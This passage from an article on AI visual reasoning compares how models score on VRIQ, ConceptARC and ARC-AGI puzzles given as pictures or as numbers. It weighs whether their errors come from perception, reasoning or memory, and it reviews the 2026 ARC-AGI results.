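|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters) | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 12.5 (2 of 16) |
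| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90.0 (27 of 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 (28 of 32) |

When the two weakest models described a puzzle incorrectly, their answers were almost always no better than guesses. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasize that the three strongest models still got about 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly. Of Claude Opus 5's 19 wrong answers, 16 followed a correct description, as did 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 25.

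That looks like the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result, with reasoning now causing most errors. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well after a description the judge marked faulty as after one it marked correct. They probably used details of the picture that they had left out of the description, and they may have worked on the puzzle before describing the picture.

A wrong answer after a description judged correct could still come from poor perception, because the judge allowed small omissions and a small detail can decide a puzzle.

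### Supplying a correct description

The team then gave three of the models the verified description along with the image. This helps separate misreading from bad reasoning, because the models no longer depend on their own descriptions of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on sequences rose from 38.3% to 66.7%, and LLaVA-1.6's rose from 25.0% to the same 66.7%. GPT-4o gained only two to six points, since its descriptions were already good.

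Even so, GPT-4o missed between 10% and 17% of the puzzles in each category, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below 57% on finding the odd one out. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified everything in the picture but applied the wrong rule, and it still answered incorrectly after receiving the verified description. This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can read an image correctly and still reason badly. The team did not run this experiment on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

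### Giving the model tools

OpenAI's o3 attempted all the VRIQ puzzles with and without a tool that let it crop, enlarge and rotate images and run Python code. With the tool, its average score rose from 55.8% to 82.7% on puzzles showing real things and from 33.8% to 50.4% on puzzles showing geometric shapes. The largest gain was on puzzles about rotating real things, from 40.2% to 91.8%.

o3's improvement with tools doesn't show whether its perception or its reasoning was weaker, because tools help with both. In a puzzle about a compass that turns by the same amount at each step, o3 used the tool to make a rotated copy of the compass and compared it with the options. The puzzle was supposed to test that rotation, which a person would do mentally.

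One of o3's failures combined both kinds of error. Given a sequence of growing stacks of logs, o3 counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. It then called this the Fibonacci sequence, which begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and looked for a stack of eight. It also miscounted the logs in the options. An annotator could reasonably classify the failure as a perception error, because of the miscounts, or as a reasoning error, because o3's own counts didn't match the Fibonacci sequence.

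### What a description adds

Describing an image involves choosing what matters in it, so Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that any gain from the describe-first method must come from better perception. Their reason is that each description covers one image and can't contain the rule. But in the rotation puzzle, a description that lists "a green shape" and "a small block with one yellow cell" already separates the thing that moves from the thing that controls the movement. A list of 25 coloured cells would be just as accurate and far less useful. Whether grouping the cells counts as seeing or as reasoning is partly a matter of definition.

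Describing the image also gives the model an extra step, and it turns the problem into text, which language models handle best. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in their own experiment may reflect the text format as well as the corrected information.

Some pictures are hard to put into words. *EasyARC* (2025) describes an ARC puzzle that looks like stacked rectangles. The pattern is obvious to the eye, but a description of the grid would be long and convoluted. VRIQ's description experiments left out rotation and three-dimensional puzzles for this reason, and those are the categories where tools helped o3 most on puzzles showing real objects. The experiments therefore cover the puzzles that are easiest to describe, and may understate how often models misread the others.

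Finally, error labels depend on who assigns them. GPT-5.2, which judged the VRIQ descriptions, agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of them and with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on 97.4%. Agreement was high, but the disputed labels matter more when faulty descriptions are rare. The human annotators disagreed with GPT-5.2 on about 13 of Claude Opus 5's 209 descriptions, and GPT-5.2 had marked only 30 as faulty.

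### The same puzzles as numbers and as pictures

A cleaner way to remove the difficulty of reading an image is to give the model the same problem as text. An ARC grid can be written as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour, without losing any information. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on image and text versions of ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". The table shows the percentage solved in one try, without tools.

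| Who answered | Numbers | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 |
| People | – | 73.0 |

When the puzzles were given as pictures, models often got even the size of the grid wrong. Much of the difficulty was in producing the answer, because the models had to write out every cell of the finished grid correctly. Beger and colleagues therefore also asked for the rule in words, and found that grid accuracy understated how well o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rules. With Python tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the picture puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

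When the grids were given as numbers, accuracy instead overstated how well the models reasoned. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples by accident, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Those numbers are arbitrary labels, so the model failed at abstraction, with no image to misread. The comparison with people is rough, because about 19% of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the labels in a sample.

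Giving a model the puzzle as numbers instead of an image doesn't rule out perception errors. Wang and colleagues point out that people find an ARC puzzle much harder as a list of numbers than as a picture, because the shapes disappear. A model that fails on the numbers may also have trouble recovering the shapes. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that images worked better for finding a rule and checking the result, while text worked better for applying the rule exactly.

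### Does longer thinking help a model see?

Longer thinking helps more with text than with images. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium lifted its score on the number version of ConceptARC from 68.3% to 77.1%, but its score on the image version went from 6.7% to 5.6%. Letting it run Python code raised the medium-effort image score to 29.2%, probably because it could measure the image with computer vision software.

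Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its VRIQ scores by 3.6 points on geometric shapes and 0.9 points on real objects. The gains were concentrated in a few categories, such as sequences of geometric shapes, where it gained 15 points. Its scores on three-dimensional puzzles fell by about five points in both sets. Each setting ran only once, so small differences may be noise.

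A model may fail because it loses track of the image as it writes. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ability to judge statements about an image at several points in its reasoning. Its accuracy declined as the reasoning went on, approaching the 50% expected from guessing. Training that rewarded correct judgements about the image prevented this decline, and accuracy stayed at around 90% throughout. Joshi and colleagues' DatBench audit found a similar trade-off, in which thinking models were better at mathematics but worse at reading text.

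### What the 2026 ARC-AGI scores show

ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1, and two harder versions have followed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but needs more steps of reasoning. In the 2025 competition, the winning program solved 24% of its private test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which an openly available model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, scoring 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

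These are strong results for reasoning, but according to Beger and colleagues, nearly all ARC evaluations give models the grids as numbers. A score above 90% is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model reads pictures. Exceptions include *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), whose system combined different input formats and scored 72.9%.

Familiarity with ARC may account for part of the rise in scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

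ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player must work out the rules and the goal. Each level's score is the ratio of human moves to model moves, squared, so a model that takes ten times as many moves as people gets 1%. People can solve every game, while the best models at launch scored 0.5% or less.

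Memory is a third possible cause of failure, and sorting errors into perception and reasoning would miss it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard test setup and 99.9% under one that let it keep its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 37-point gap has nothing to do with perception and probably little to do with reasoning ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves.

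Researchers disagree about whether perception held models back on these games. The ARC Prize Foundation says it didn't. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software that people had designed around some of the public games, so it could evidently interpret the frames. That isn't conclusive, because such software can also help with the interpretation. For example, *Tycho* (2026) supplies each frame as an array of numbers and can add an image, a text grid and a list of what changed.

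In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception was the main obstacle. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the frames of one game as numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves on the first level and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. With a picture, a written breakdown and the ability to run code, it needed six, compared with about ten for people. But this was one trial on one level. In a second experiment, a written briefing helped the model through a harder level, but the briefing explained how the game worked, which players are supposed to discover.

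Here models did better with pictures than with numbers, the opposite of the ConceptARC result. This may be because the tasks differ. A ConceptARC answer has to be exact in every cell, while a game player mainly needs to know where things are, which is hard to work out from 4,096 numbers.

Two competition entries suggest that better perception alone wasn't enough. Banwait's system, which adds a program that analyses each frame, scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with the same openly available model, type of graphics card and nine-hour limit. Its agents kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, though Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices.

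The best models have closed most of the gap with people on grids given as exact numbers. The gap on pictures was still wide for the models VRIQ tested, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 70.9% on its geometric puzzles, about 19 points below people. Even the leading models still miss many simple visual questions on PerceptionBench and HumanSightBench. VRIQ did not test GPT-6 Astra or its successors. Repeating Beger and colleagues' experiment with those models, using the same puzzles once as numbers and once as pictures, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from reading the image.
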